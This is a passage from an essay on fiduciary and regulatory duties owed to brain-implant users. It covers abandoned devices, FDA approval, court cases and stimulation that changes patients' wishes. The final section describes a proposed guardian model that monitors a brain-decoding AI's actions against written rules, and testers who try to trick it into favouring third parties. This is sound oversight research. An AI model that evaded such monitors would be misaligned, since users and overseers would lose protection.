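Withdrawing support for a brain implant is a closer fit than Otto's notebook for Clark and Chalmers's suggestion that interfering with someone's surroundings can be as serious as interfering with the person. American law offers a modest parallel, since someone who grabs a person's cane can be liable for battery, as if they had grabbed the person. But a company that stops paying its technicians touches nobody, so the parallel helps explain the harm without giving users a legal claim.

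A duty of loyalty would have affected one decision in Leggett's case, whether to sell her the implant. NeuroVista could not have refused merely to protect the value of its proprietary parts. It might still have refused because an implant nobody monitored was unsafe, and that could have been loyal. But she most needed money and skilled people to maintain the device, and she could not have obtained either by enforcing a duty against a bankrupt company.

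### Withdrawal after approval, and withdrawal for good reasons

NeuroVista's implant was experimental, but companies can also abandon implants that regulators have approved. The Californian company Second Sight sold an approved retinal implant, the Argus II, which gave some blind people a rough form of vision. A camera on a pair of glasses captured the scene, a processor worn on the body converted it into signals, and electrodes stimulated the retina.

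In 2022 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that more than 350 people had Second Sight's implants. By then the company had stopped making the Argus II, laid off most of its staff and come close to bankruptcy. When one user, Jeroen Perk, broke his processor, the company could not help him, and he had to look for a replacement among other users and their doctors. Second Sight merged with another company later in 2022.

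The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Argus II in 2013 under a humanitarian exemption for devices that treat rare conditions. The exemption now covers conditions affecting fewer than 8,000 people a year in the United States (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026, *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access*). Because so few patients need them, devices that qualify for this easier route are harder to sustain as a business.

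The Autonomic Technologies case raises the question of loyalty most clearly. In 2019 the company halted its trials of a stimulator for cluster headaches. Saver and Saver report that more than 700 people who had used the device wanted to continue, but the company would not let them adjust the software their implants needed. They got access to it only after another firm bought the intellectual property and the FDA gave the device a priority status.

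Biotechnology companies usually want to keep their intellectual property free of commitments to users, because that makes it easier to restructure the business or repay creditors. There is no evidence that this was Autonomic's motive. But if a company withholds software from people whose implants depend on it to get a better price for its patents, it puts its own interests ahead of theirs. The no-conflict rule forbids that, and obeying it would not require the company to pay for lifelong care.

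Other withdrawals are easier to defend. St. Jude Medical stopped BROADEN, a trial of brain stimulation for severe depression, because participants with active implants had not improved significantly more than the control group after six months. Forty-four people believed that the treatment had helped them and asked to keep their implants. The company had agreed in advance to pay for either removal or rechargeable batteries, but not for maintenance or further surgery, which some participants could not afford. A loyal company can stop developing a treatment that does not seem to work. It is harder to say how much the company owes to someone who may be an exception to the average result.

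### Permission to test an implant

A company that wants to test a high-risk implant on people in the United States needs the FDA's permission, known as an investigational device exemption. It also needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants. In its 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation, the FDA said that testing these devices generally requires both. The guidance doesn't cover wearable BCIs, and Chile's health authority decided that Emotiv's headset was not a medical device.

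The guidance recommends following participants for at least a year, because nobody yet knows how well implanted electrodes last. It also recommends testing the device in people's homes, where conditions are harder than in a laboratory, and checking that caregivers can operate it safely. Under the guidance, companies should plan for the possible removal of the implant, and consent forms should not encourage participants to overestimate their chance of benefit. Companies are not required to follow these recommendations, but they must follow the regulations on trials and consent.

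Neuralink's implant is at the trial stage. The FDA allowed the company's first trial in people, the PRIME study, in May 2023, and the first participant received the implant in January 2024. The permission lets Neuralink collect evidence from participants, but it does not allow the company to sell the implant and is not a finding that the implant works.

Noland Arbaugh, the first participant in Neuralink's trial, received an implant that let him control a computer. Some of its threads came loose in his brain, and for a time it looked as if surgeons would have to remove the implant, but later changes allowed him to keep it. He said it had been "very, very hard to give up" what he had been able to do.

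### Permission to sell it

A company normally needs premarket approval from the FDA before it can sell a high-risk implant. The FDA reviews the results of clinical trials and decides whether they give "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. NeuroPace spent 16 years and more than $315 million getting its epilepsy implant approved, according to Saver and Saver.

A company can often take a quicker route, without new trials, if its implant is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. The FDA's "breakthrough" programme speeds up review of devices that treat life-threatening or severely disabling conditions, and lets the agency accept more uncertainty about their benefits and risks. Parts of Neuralink's system have this status. The humanitarian exemption that Second Sight used requires evidence of safety and probable benefit, but not the usual proof of effectiveness.

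Even full approval rests on trials that are usually much shorter than the time people will live with the implant, so the evidence may not include later changes to personality, mood or thinking.

In March 2026, China approved an implanted BCI called NEO, which Tsinghua University developed with the company Neuracle. NEO's electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain instead of entering the tissue, and people with spinal cord injuries use it to control a glove that helps them grasp objects. China's regulator, like the FDA, sorts medical devices into three risk classes and reviews evidence on high-risk devices before they go on sale.

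Regulators have judged the safety and effectiveness of NEO for people who receive it as an approved treatment, but they have not yet done so for the implant in Neuralink's trial. But Second Sight's customers also had an approved device. Approval is based on the evidence available at the time, and cannot guarantee that the maker will still be supplying parts ten years later.

In March 2025, China's health insurance authority created separate price categories for implanting a brain-computer interface and for removing one. This gives hospitals a recognised way to charge for removal, but it does not settle who pays.

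### Changes and checks after approval

Decoders need regular adjustment because a user's brain signals change over time. In the United States, a manufacturer ordinarily needs new approval for a change that affects a high-risk device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which the company specifies the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The company can then make those changes without applying each time. The FDA followed a similar principle when it allowed Paradromics to connect its implant to more phones and computers after agreed tests.

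This arrangement is useful for a speech implant, since users should not have to wait months for a better decoder. How well it protects them depends on what the agreed tests measure. Tests that measure only the average number of wrong words could easily miss a paid bias toward Penny's café that affects a few unclear sentences a month.

The FDA can require further studies after approval, and it can order extra monitoring of implants intended to stay in the body for more than a year. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and major malfunctions. Doctors and patients are often the first to notice problems, but they can choose whether to report them.

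The system works less well than these powers suggest. Saver and Saver cite an investigation of high-risk devices that found companies had completed and published only about a third of the planned studies eight to ten years after approval. Another analysis found that when the FDA recalled neural implants, the recall process began an average of 15 years after approval. A manufacturer that already earns money from an implant has little reason to look hard for problems with it.

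### What the FDA does not require

Saver and Saver find nothing in the FDA's statute or regulations that clearly requires the agency to consider whether people will be able to keep using an implant after a trial or after surgery. The closest the FDA comes is advising researchers to treat medical problems arising from a study, even if treatment continues after the study ends. This would help someone with an infected implant, but not someone whose implant is causing no medical problems but needs a new battery.

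Review boards could ask about long-term support before approving a trial, but the regulations give them little guidance. Boards also lose most of their power once the trial ends, because they cannot withdraw approval from a finished study. They can only threaten to reject the company's future trials, which has no effect if the company has closed.

Consent rules require researchers to tell participants about circumstances in which they expect to end someone's participation, but do not expressly require them to list the business reasons why a sponsor might stop the whole trial. Under one consent form for a depression implant, battery replacement surgery would be the responsibility of "you or your third party payer". Saver and Saver think such a sentence probably complies with the regulations, but it leaves out facts that a fiduciary would have to disclose, such as how long the company can afford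 to keep operating.

The FDA requires companies to disclose the financial interests of researchers who run their trials, because those interests might bias the results. But it approves devices based on whether they are safe and effective, and a speech implant could meet that standard even if its maker planned to sell influence over how it decodes ambiguous words. The FDA could object if the influence made the decoder noticeably less accurate, but it has no general duty to ask who pays the company or what they get in return.

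Users also have no right to transfer their implant to another provider. Most hospitals with a cardiology department can support a pacemaker, but a brain implant often depends on staff at one research centre or on the manufacturer. Patents and copyright can prevent anyone else from changing the implant's software. In 2025 Apple announced a protocol that lets BCIs control its products, but it does not let another company take over an implant from its manufacturer.

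An unsupported implant can make it harder to get a new one. The FDA guidance advises companies to consider excluding people with other active implants from BCI trials. This is sensible for safety, but someone whose manufacturer has failed might need surgery before she could join a competitor's study. Foulkes and colleagues add that an existing brain stimulator can complicate routine care such as MRI scans, so the first company's withdrawal may also affect treatment unrelated to its device.

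### The doctor's duty of loyalty

The treating doctor owes the user loyalty more clearly than anyone else in this system. The leading American case on doctors' conflicts of interest is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). John Moore went to the university's medical centre in Los Angeles for leukaemia treatment. His doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen and kept taking blood and other samples from him for years afterwards. Golde did not tell Moore that he was using Moore's cells in research he expected to profit from. The university patented a cell line made from the cells.

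California's Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose any personal interest, in research or money, that might affect his medical judgement. If Moore's allegations were true, he could sue Golde for breach of fiduciary duty or for failing to obtain informed consent. But the court rejected Moore's claim that he still owned the cells. It also held that the university, another researcher and two companies owed him no fiduciary duty of their own, because they were not his doctors.

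Under this rule, a surgeon who owns shares in an implant company must tell a patient about them before recommending its product. The rule is much less useful against a conflict of interest inside the company, because the surgeon cannot see the implant's software and may not know about payments that affect its language model. The company controls the software but does not owe the patient the loyalty that the surgeon does.

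The doctor's duty does not guarantee continued support either. A doctor who warns a patient that later care is limited may have met the duty of disclosure, and can usually end the relationship after giving the patient notice and time to find someone else. A negligence claim is also difficult, because courts generally judge doctors by their profession's normal practice. If doctors normally offer little support after a clinical trial, one who does the same has not clearly fallen below the standard.

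The duty is weaker still when the doctor is running an experiment. A researcher has to follow the study's protocol and produce knowledge that may help other people, so she cannot always put one participant first. Some scholars argue that participants entrust part of their health to researchers, who should owe them a duty of care limited to that part. Saver and Saver find the idea intriguing but say that courts have not clearly adopted it.

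### Why manufacturers have escaped the duty

The closest American cases on a manufacturer's duty involve Amgen, a drug company. Participants in its trials had tubes surgically implanted to deliver an experimental Parkinson's drug directly into their brains. Amgen ended the trials after disappointing results and safety concerns. Some participants believed the drug had transformed their lives and sued to keep receiving it. The FDA had told Amgen it could supply the drug to certain people on compassionate grounds, but the company declined.

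The participants lost. In *Abney v. Amgen* (2006), a federal appeals court found that the consent form was an agreement with the researchers, not with Amgen. The researchers had no authority to make promises for the company, and Amgen had made no clear promise itself. The court also found that Amgen owed the participants no fiduciary duty, because it had dealt with them only indirectly. In a related case, *Suthers v. Amgen* (2005), a trial court said that such a duty would conflict with the sponsor's responsibility to the study as a whole.

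These decisions resemble *Hopcraft*, where dependence was not enough without an undertaking to serve. But they apply less well to some implant companies than to Amgen. A BCI maker may receive a participant's neural data and update the software that interprets it, so their relationship is harder to describe as remote. Some companies also speak publicly about the help they will give participants. When Neuralink announced two operations in July 2025, it wrote that it looked forward to "supporting them on their Neuralink journey."

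A lawyer could present that post as evidence of an undertaking, but it would be weak evidence, because the judges in *Abney* wanted a clear promise and the post does not specify what support Neuralink will provide or for how long. Foulkes and colleagues predict that courts might still treat brain implants differently from earlier experimental treatments, given how dependent participants become.

The concern about the study as a whole is a good reason not to make a sponsor pursue each participant's best interests, since a company must be free to stop a trial if the evidence no longer supports the treatment. But that concern doesn't justify rejecting the narrower rules against conflicts of interest and secret profits, because a sponsor can follow its protocol exactly without selling influence over a decoder or withholding old software to raise the price of its patents.

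### Money that survives the company

Both 2026 articles, published together in the North Carolina Law Review, recommend that companies plan for the end of a trial before it begins. They differ on whether brain implants deserve special rules. Foulkes and colleagues argue for special rules because participants have often exhausted other treatments and removal requires more surgery. When stimulation stops, symptoms can come back worse than before. One person with a depression implant said, "If this turns off, I get sick again."

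Saver and Saver reply that people can depend as heavily on heart devices, or on drugs such as Amgen's, as on brain implants. They worry that stricter rules for brain implants alone would push investment towards other treatments, so they would apply their proposals to any technology that carries a risk of abandonment. Their point about fairness is persuasive, but it supports wider protection and is no reason to leave implant users without it in the meantime.

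Their main proposal is that review boards require funding for later support as well as a plan. Before a trial began, the company or research team would have to post a bond, buy insurance or put money in a separate account. A board could waive the requirement only by giving written reasons. If the company failed, participants would not have to sue it or wait behind its other creditors.

Saver and Saver propose separate rules for a decision to stop on medical grounds. The company would set out its criteria in advance, and independent experts would check whether the evidence met them. They also want plans for continued access if another firm buys the device, and technical standards that let companies maintain one another's implants. Shared battery designs would be a simple start.

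Foulkes and colleagues propose less detailed remedies. They support requiring researchers to budget for later care in their grants and describe it in consent documents, and sharing the cost through insurance or partnerships between public bodies and companies. They also mention legislation and new kinds of contract, but leave the details for future work.

A trust would be especially suitable for holding the money, and Saver and Saver suggest one for research that public grants support. A company's creditors generally cannot reach property that the company has properly placed in trust for participants. The trustee would also owe loyalty to the participants, even if no court would impose that duty on the manufacturer. With such a fund, Leggett would have had a fiduciary with money to help her when NeuroVista had neither the means nor the obligation to do so.

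Money alone might not have saved her implant, since somebody would still have had to understand and maintain it. Saver and Saver accept this but say a fund could at least pay for standard treatment instead. A paralysed person who communicates through a BCI may have no comparable standard treatment, so the fund would also need rights to the software and technical documents.

### Whether the cost would stop trials

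The main objection to these proposals is that they would make trials too expensive. A start-up would have to find the money early, when it has little to spare and does not know whether its device works. If the cost discouraged it from starting, future patients, whom nobody could identify, would lose a possible treatment.

The size of the fund would depend on how many people have the implant and what the fund covers. Replacing an obsolete spinal cord stimulator costs $40,000, by one estimate. Setting aside that amount per person would have required roughly $600,000 for NeuroVista's 15 participants and $28 million for Autonomic's 700 users. The first sum is small beside the $315 million that NeuroPace spent on reaching approval, but the second could be enough to stop a company from going ahead. Neither sum would cover decades of software maintenance.

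Some evidence suggests that planning itself is manageable. Foulkes and colleagues describe an international survey of researchers running neural implant trials, in which 88% had included plans for later access in their submissions to review boards and 77% had put them in consent documents. But the survey could not include trials that never began because of the expected cost. A written plan is also much cheaper than a guaranteed fund, so these figures do not refute the objection to Saver and Saver's proposal.

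When NeuroPace ran into financial trouble, nobody had agreed who would pay for participants' later care, and hospitals and insurers refused to cover it. NeuroPace eventually donated devices, and doctors treated uninsured participants without charge, while the hospitals promised only to look for free or discounted care. Because there was no fund, the cost fell on whoever was willing to bear it, and it could easily have fallen on the patients.

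A related objection is that participants can accept the risk themselves. Someone with no other treatment may reasonably prefer a few years with an implant to none. In one interview study, some participants thought it fair to pay for later access if researchers had warned them. A rule that prevented such trials would be hard to justify to the people it was meant to protect.

That argument depends on participants understanding what they accept. In research that Saver and Saver cite, about a third of participants could not remember any discussion of post-trial access just days or weeks later. They may have understood the discussion at the time, but their forgetting it is a reason not to let a signature remove every obligation. Review boards could use the proposed waiver for small, promising trials that could not otherwise go ahead, if participants were told plainly who would pay for batteries,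 repairs and removal.

The objection about cost is much weaker against a duty to release software. A company that has given up on an implant could license the code and manuals to another firm solely for the care of existing users. It would keep its patents and could still sell them. Preparing the files and checking their security would cost far less than employing engineers for the rest of each user's life.

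## A stimulator that changed what its user wanted

When NeuroVista failed, Rita Leggett was sure she wanted to keep her implant, so a loyal company would have known her wishes. An implant that stimulates the brain can make a user's wishes much harder to rely on, because the electrical current may change them.

Deep brain stimulation sends an electric current from a unit in the chest to electrodes implanted deep in the brain. It is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, which makes movement slow, stiff and shaky. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch patient whose stimulator let him move but also made him manic.

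### One man in two states

The man had lived with the stimulator for three years when his doctors admitted him to hospital. He was behaving chaotically, had an inflated idea of his own importance and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed.

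They could not find a setting that let him both move and think clearly. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that the margin between too little current and too much had narrowed as his disease advanced.

That left two options. He could live in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, because they judged him competent in that state. He chose the stimulator and the ward, and entered a regional psychiatric hospital as a legally committed patient.

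Nothing suggests that his doctors or the device's maker stood to gain from his answer, so this is not a case of disloyalty. But it shows that even someone with no conflict of interest can find it hard to work out what loyalty requires. A fiduciary serves the user's interests, and usually learns what an adult's interests are by asking. This man's answer, and his ability to give one, depended on a setting that somebody else controlled.

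Tablets give patients more independence than stimulators do. Leentjens and colleagues point out that someone who dislikes a drug can stop taking it, whereas people with stimulators largely depend on a doctor to adjust the settings. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, add that a drug wears off between doses, which regularly reminds the patient what life is like without it. Stimulation often continues until someone acts to stop it, so patients may be under its influence when they decide whether to keep it.

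### Present wishes and earlier ones

A provider could follow what the user wants now. The law in England and Wales does this for competent patients. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person has capacity for a decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Meier and D'Sa (2025) note in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* that an earlier decision cannot bind a patient who still has capacity. But this rule would not have helped the Dutch patient during his mania, when he was not competent to decide.

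Present wishes can be unreliable even in someone who passes the test for capacity. Meier and D'Sa imagine Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and then develops bowel cancer. Her stimulator lowers her mood. When it is on, she refuses a long operation that might remove the cancer, because the risks and recovery seem unbearable. When it is off, she feels able to face the operation. She has capacity both times, so whoever chooses when to ask her may determine her answer.

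The device could not have influenced the wishes she had before the implant, but those wishes may not address the question. When the Dutch patient agreed to surgery, he presumably hoped to move better and stay sane. Three years later he could no longer have both, and his doctors could not work out from that hope which to give up.

Earlier wishes are also a poor guide when the illness affects what someone wants. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* describes changing unwanted thoughts and behaviour as the main purpose of stimulation for the disorder. A provider that always followed the person's wishes from before treatment would be following wishes that the disorder had partly shaped.

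### Asking with the stimulator off

The Dutch doctors asked their patient to choose while he was unstimulated, which seems the best available approach in his case. He was competent and had some idea, from experience, of what each condition was like.

The unstimulated self is not always the real one. Switching off the current removes most of its effects, but not the scarring around the electrodes or three years of advancing disease. It can also take away the capacity to decide. Meier and D'Sa give the invented example of Margaret, whose stimulator controls her epilepsy. When it is off, seizures make it hard for her to retain and weigh information, so her doctors should ask for her decision while it is on. The Dutch doctors were right to ask with the stimulator off because that was when their patient could decide.

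Glannon argues in *Stimulating brains, altering minds* that desperation, or even mild depression, does not by itself make a decision irrational or uninformed. He is responding to the worry that a bedridden man would agree to anything that let him move. His reply seems right, because the man's disability was one of the facts he had to weigh, and offering to relieve it was not a trick.

If a patient is competent both with the stimulator on and with it off, Meier and D'Sa recommend asking her about treatment in each state, after waiting for the effects of the change to settle. If her answers match, the doctor can go ahead. If they differ, the doctor could follow the answer from her usual state, the latest answer or the earliest one. The doctor could also record her reasons word for word in one state and show them to her in the other, or redesign the treatment options until she chooses the same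 one in both states.

Three of these methods would have failed the Dutch patient. His usual state was the manic one, and both his earliest and latest answers would have depended on when the doctors asked. Showing him his own reasons might have helped him reflect, but he could not have assessed them competently while manic. Meier and D'Sa acknowledge the deeper limit that a patient is always either stimulated or not, and so has no neutral position from which to compare the two states.

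The most useful help would have been to find a better option, which doctors can now often do. *Mania induced by STN-DBS* (Prange, Lin and colleagues, 2022) followed 111 consecutive Parkinson's patients for a year after surgery. Eighteen became manic, and in 12 of them the mania resolved within a month after doctors moved the stimulation to another part of the same small brain structure and changed the patients' drugs. A loyal provider should therefore look hard for a better setting before asking a patient to choose between being able to move and being free of mania.

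### Best interests

Another approach is to ask what would be best for the user, whatever the user wants. In the Dutch case, this gives no clear answer, because doctors might disagree about whether the patient was better off manic on a psychiatric ward or lying in bed all day with a clear mind.

People also disagree about this in their own cases. Glannon contrasts the Dutch patient with Sigmund Freud, who had painful mouth cancer for years and refused anything stronger than aspirin until near the end. Freud reportedly said he would rather "think in torment" than be unable to think clearly, so applying a single objective standard would mean overruling either him or the Dutch patient.

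Glannon also asks whether mania changed the patient so much that the man who would enjoy being able to move was no longer the man who had chosen it. He answers that the patient could probably remember losing control of his body and feel relief at getting it back, which is enough continuity to say that he benefited. Leentjens and colleagues put less weight on whether someone's identity has changed, since divorce and bereavement also change people, and more on whether the patient experiences the change as disruptive or liberating. That is sensible for most patients but risky in mania, which can feel liberating while it ruins someone's finances.

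Philosophers disagree about what the Dutch patient was trying to protect. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, notes that Glannon reads the case as being about autonomy, while Felicitas Kraemer thinks authenticity mattered more to him. Richter considers such readings somewhat speculative, especially when they rest on a single patient. A company would have even less basis for claiming to know its users' authentic selves.

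The law on guardians rarely uses a purely objective test either. Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, anyone who decides for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests, but must also consider their past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. An American model law from 2017 requires a guardian to make the choice the person would have made if able, unless that choice would cause unreasonable harm. Under either rule, the Dutch patient's competent choice would have counted heavily.

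### Instructions that bind a later self

The patient's decision was rather like an advance directive, in which a competent person says how doctors should treat them once they can no longer decide. But Glannon points out that someone with dementia loses capacity gradually and permanently, whereas this man lost his as soon as the stimulator came on and could regain it whenever someone turned the device off.

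Glannon argues that because the patient could recover his capacity, his doctors had to offer to stop the stimulation later and ask him again. But if he competently refused such a review in advance, they would have to respect that too. This second claim is hard to accept without qualification, because a man who has never spent a year on a psychiatric ward cannot know how it will seem to him afterwards, and the review he refuses may be his only chance to change his mind. Regular reviews should at least be the default, and nobody who earns money from continued stimulation should suggest that he give them up.

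Trust law offers a partial model for binding instructions. A trustee follows the terms of the trust even if the beneficiary would now prefer something else. Someone who puts her own savings in trust in case she develops dementia both sets those terms and is protected by them. In the United States, she generally needs mental capacity to revoke the trust, so a wish she forms while confused does not undo her plan. A stimulator's user could leave similar instructions about its settings, but he would have a stronger claim to regular reviews because his capacity can return.

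Psychiatric advance directives are a closer comparison, because they also deal with illness that comes and goes. Dutch law has allowed a form of these called self-binding declarations since 2008, after the stimulator case. Psychiatric patients make them while well, agreeing to compulsory care that they may resist when ill. The usual aim is to end an episode of illness, whereas the stimulator patient wanted nearly the opposite, accepting mania so that he could move.

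The law in England and Wales gives such instructions less effect. A patient can refuse a treatment in advance but cannot demand one, and mental health law has allowed doctors to override some refusals. *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act* (Pugh, Aziz and colleagues, 2019) argued that the Act then in force could even permit deep brain stimulation for a psychiatric disorder without the patient's consent, and called for specific safeguards. A person who feared this could not rely on an advance refusal alone.

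### Loyalty without the power to overrule

These difficulties raise a serious objection to a strong duty of loyalty. If the company behind a stimulator must pursue its user's best interests, it may decide that the device produced his wishes and override them. In the Dutch case, a company with remote access could have turned down the current for the man's own good and left him in bed. The same duty could justify keeping the current on when a user wants it off.

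A narrower duty avoids this. As with chatbots, a legislature can forbid a provider to influence users for its own gain without giving it power to decide what is good for them. The Dutch patient and his doctors would choose the settings under ordinary medical law. The company would have to carry out their decision, warn them of known effects on mood and judgement, and keep its commercial interests out of the software. Meier and D’Sa defend a similar limit for doctors, who may recommend another setting to a competent patient but not insist on it.

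The narrower duty does not settle which of a patient's wishes the doctors should follow. The most defensible rule is to consult him in every state in which he can decide and look for an option he accepts in all of them. If there is none, the rule is to follow a choice he made while competent and let him revisit it.

The ability to change wishes also creates a problem within the duty of loyalty. Informed consent is supposed to protect the user and normally excuses a conflict of interest, but a stimulator might make its user more willing to consent. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reports work from Valerie Voon's laboratory in which stimulation through the lower contacts of the electrode made Parkinson's patients seek more risk. If the maker of a stimulator asked a user for permission to sell her brain recordings, she might agree partly because the stimulation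 was making her unusually optimistic.

For this kind of consent, the law could adopt the practice of asking twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off, and treat conflicting answers as a refusal. That rule would be too blunt for cancer surgery, where a patient may die if she refuses, but a user loses very little if her recordings are not sold. If she could not safely switch off the stimulator, or did not want to, the company would not have her permission and could not sell them.

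### How often stimulation changes people

Researchers dispute how common such changes are, which partly determines how much this matters in practice. Frederic Gilbert, who also interviewed NeuroVista's participants, and his colleagues argued in a review that ethicists had created a "bubble" of concern from a handful of cases. Pugh and colleagues report that, in this review, only 12.5% of first-hand studies offered significant evidence linking stimulation to changes in personality, identity or related traits, and that the eight studies that had investigated such changes lacked control groups.

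Pugh and colleagues agree that the changes seem relatively rare. They doubt that better trials could easily show whether the current causes them directly. Someone who can suddenly walk again may become more assertive simply because his life has changed, and switching off the stimulator stops the current and also takes away his ability to walk. To separate the two possible causes, researchers would need a comparison group whose symptoms had improved as much by other means, and few such patients exist. Pugh and colleagues think the changes matter morally whatever their cause.

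The cause of a personality change does matter for a duty of loyalty, though. A company cannot easily exploit a change that comes from being able to walk again. But if stimulation through a particular contact on the electrode directly increases risk-taking, whoever controls that contact has some control over the user's decisions.

*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) provides the most reassuring evidence. Before surgery, Parkinson's patients named the three characteristics they most feared losing, and they and their care partners rated these again six and 12 months after it. Among the 49 patients who completed the study, the average ratings rose. At six months, four patients reported a meaningful loss in at least one characteristic, while 23 reported a meaningful gain. The study had no control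 group, and it could miss changes in traits patients had not thought to worry about, such as caution with money.

Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, found less encouraging results. Twelve of 17 patients with stimulators said they had become less outgoing, and 14 of their relatives reported more emotional instability. But the sample was tiny, and participants were recalling changes, often over several years. Relatives of 11 of the 15 patients who received medication through a pump also reported more emotional instability, so the disease may explain much of the change.

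Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, reviewed the wider evidence and named the lack of randomised trials as a general weakness. The findings can be reconciled, because most patients probably keep or regain the traits they value, while a minority go through a serious change that doctors can often reverse. Prange's figure of 16% for mania is too high to ignore, but it does not mean that 16% of patients have a permanent change in personality.

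Patients may also be the last to notice such a change. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people who were delighted with their improved movement and reported no side effects, while their families described damaging behaviour typical of hypomania, a milder form of mania. New stimulator settings resolved the hypomania. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes*, patients and carers rated the patient's personality similarly before surgery, but afterwards carers saw a decline that patients did not. A company that judged its stimulator by user satisfaction could therefore miss the harm, or find it convenient not to look for it. Relatives can help detect a change, but they may have interests of their own, so their views should not replace a competent user's decision.

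### Stimulators that adjust themselves

An adaptive, or closed-loop, stimulator adjusts its own current, whereas a conventional one keeps the same settings until someone changes them. In Parkinson's disease, the adaptive device usually follows beta activity, a brain rhythm that tends to strengthen when movement is slow and stiff. It delivers more current when the rhythm rises above a set threshold and less when the rhythm falls.

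The FDA approved the first adaptive system for Parkinson's disease, made by Medtronic, in February 2025. Medtronic's main trial enrolled people who were already doing well on constant stimulation, and most did about as well on adaptive stimulation. The trial did not randomly assign people to the two kinds, so it is weak evidence that adaptive stimulation is better. In a small blinded trial at the University of California, San Francisco, published in 2024, four patients spent roughly half as much time with their most troublesome symptom on adaptive stimulation as on constant stimulation.

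A clinician selects the signal the device follows, the thresholds, and the highest and lowest current it may deliver, all from the options the manufacturer includes in the software. Richter argues that people can hand over operational and strategic decisions to such a system without losing their moral autonomy. On that view, the stimulator can adjust the current from moment to moment, but the user should decide how much mental change he will accept in return for steadier hands.

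Researchers who run trials of adaptive stimulators share some of these concerns. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the researchers brought up effects on personality and identity. One worried that someone might manipulate a patient's behaviour "either inadvertently or maliciously." Others mentioned patients who do not recognise that their mental state is harming them.

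The choice of target would be more sensitive in a device that adjusted mood. Scientists are already looking for brain signals that predict recovery from depression. If a company charged a monthly fee for such a stimulator, it might earn more by setting the default target slightly too high, since cheerful customers rarely cancel. Even if the user were pleased with the result and the device passed every safety test, the no-conflict rule would forbid the company to choose the target to increase its revenue.

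An adaptive device also makes it harder to ask someone twice, because the current varies even while the device is on. A user might agree to something at ten under one level of current and refuse it at noon under another. Before a major decision, her doctor could hold the current steady at two or three levels and ask her at each. The device would also need to record its settings, so she could later check how much current it was delivering when she agreed.

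## The proposal to make brain-reading AI a fiduciary by design and by statute

An adaptive stimulator changes its current faster than anyone could approve each change, so asking the user's permission is of limited use. In *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) proposed building a fiduciary's duties into the software of such devices and backing them with a statute. Bhattacharjee is a computer scientist at Yale. Farahany, a law professor at Duke, has pointed out that ChatGPT owes its users no fiduciary duty.

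### What users cannot check

The paper concerns brain foundation models. Developers often train these models without hand-labeled data, by hiding part of a brain recording and having the model predict what is missing. One such model, BrainWave, processed more than 40,000 hours of recordings. Developers can then adapt a trained model to a new user or task with little extra data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that these models cannot read arbitrary thoughts, and that consumer headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress. They are more worried about a model that also acts, for example by moving a robotic arm or adjusting a brain stimulator.

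Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that users of brain-computer interfaces cannot spot errors the way a typist can spot a typo, because the software works from probabilities and people cannot observe their own brain signals. The device may also act within milliseconds, before its user could stop it, and respond to signals she was never conscious of sending. Over years, her brain may adapt to the device and leave her more dependent on it. They conclude that consent cannot protect her, and that whoever holds this much power over her should owe her the duties that a doctor owes a patient or a lawyer owes a client.

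The argument does not fit every device. Casey Harrell, for example, reads each sentence on a screen before his implant speaks it, and he can usually tell whether it is right. The argument is much stronger for devices that infer mood or attention, or that act on signals their users cannot feel.

Under the proposal, the duty of loyalty would require the fiduciary not to put profit or a third party's interests ahead of the user's welfare, and to disclose facts that might affect its ability to serve her. The duty of care would require competent design, testing and monitoring, and support for her ability to make informed decisions. The duty of confidentiality would require exposing as little revealing brain data as possible and sharing it only with informed consent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this approach could be less burdensome than laws that treat all neural data as equally sensitive,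 because a fiduciary system could protect the most revealing signals strictly and leave cruder ones available for legitimate uses.

### A second model that checks the first

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main technical proposal is a guardian model that oversees the model decoding the user's brain signals. When the decoding model proposes an action or a transfer of data, the guardian checks it against a written set of fiduciary rules, such as a ban on exposing brain data without consent, and then allows, blocks or redirects it. They liken this to Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic developed for chatbots. But Constitutional AI uses written principles mainly to train a model, whereas the guardian would also have to check actions while someone was using the device.

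Doctors, lawyers and ethicists would help to train the guardian through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They would judge its decisions in simulated cases, such as a request to store or share neural data, and reward the ones that respected its duties. The guardian could also learn from examples of how professionals handle sensitive information, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Testers would then try to trick it into favouring third parties. Developers might be able to prove mathematically that the system could not break simple rules, such as a ban on transmitting raw recordings.

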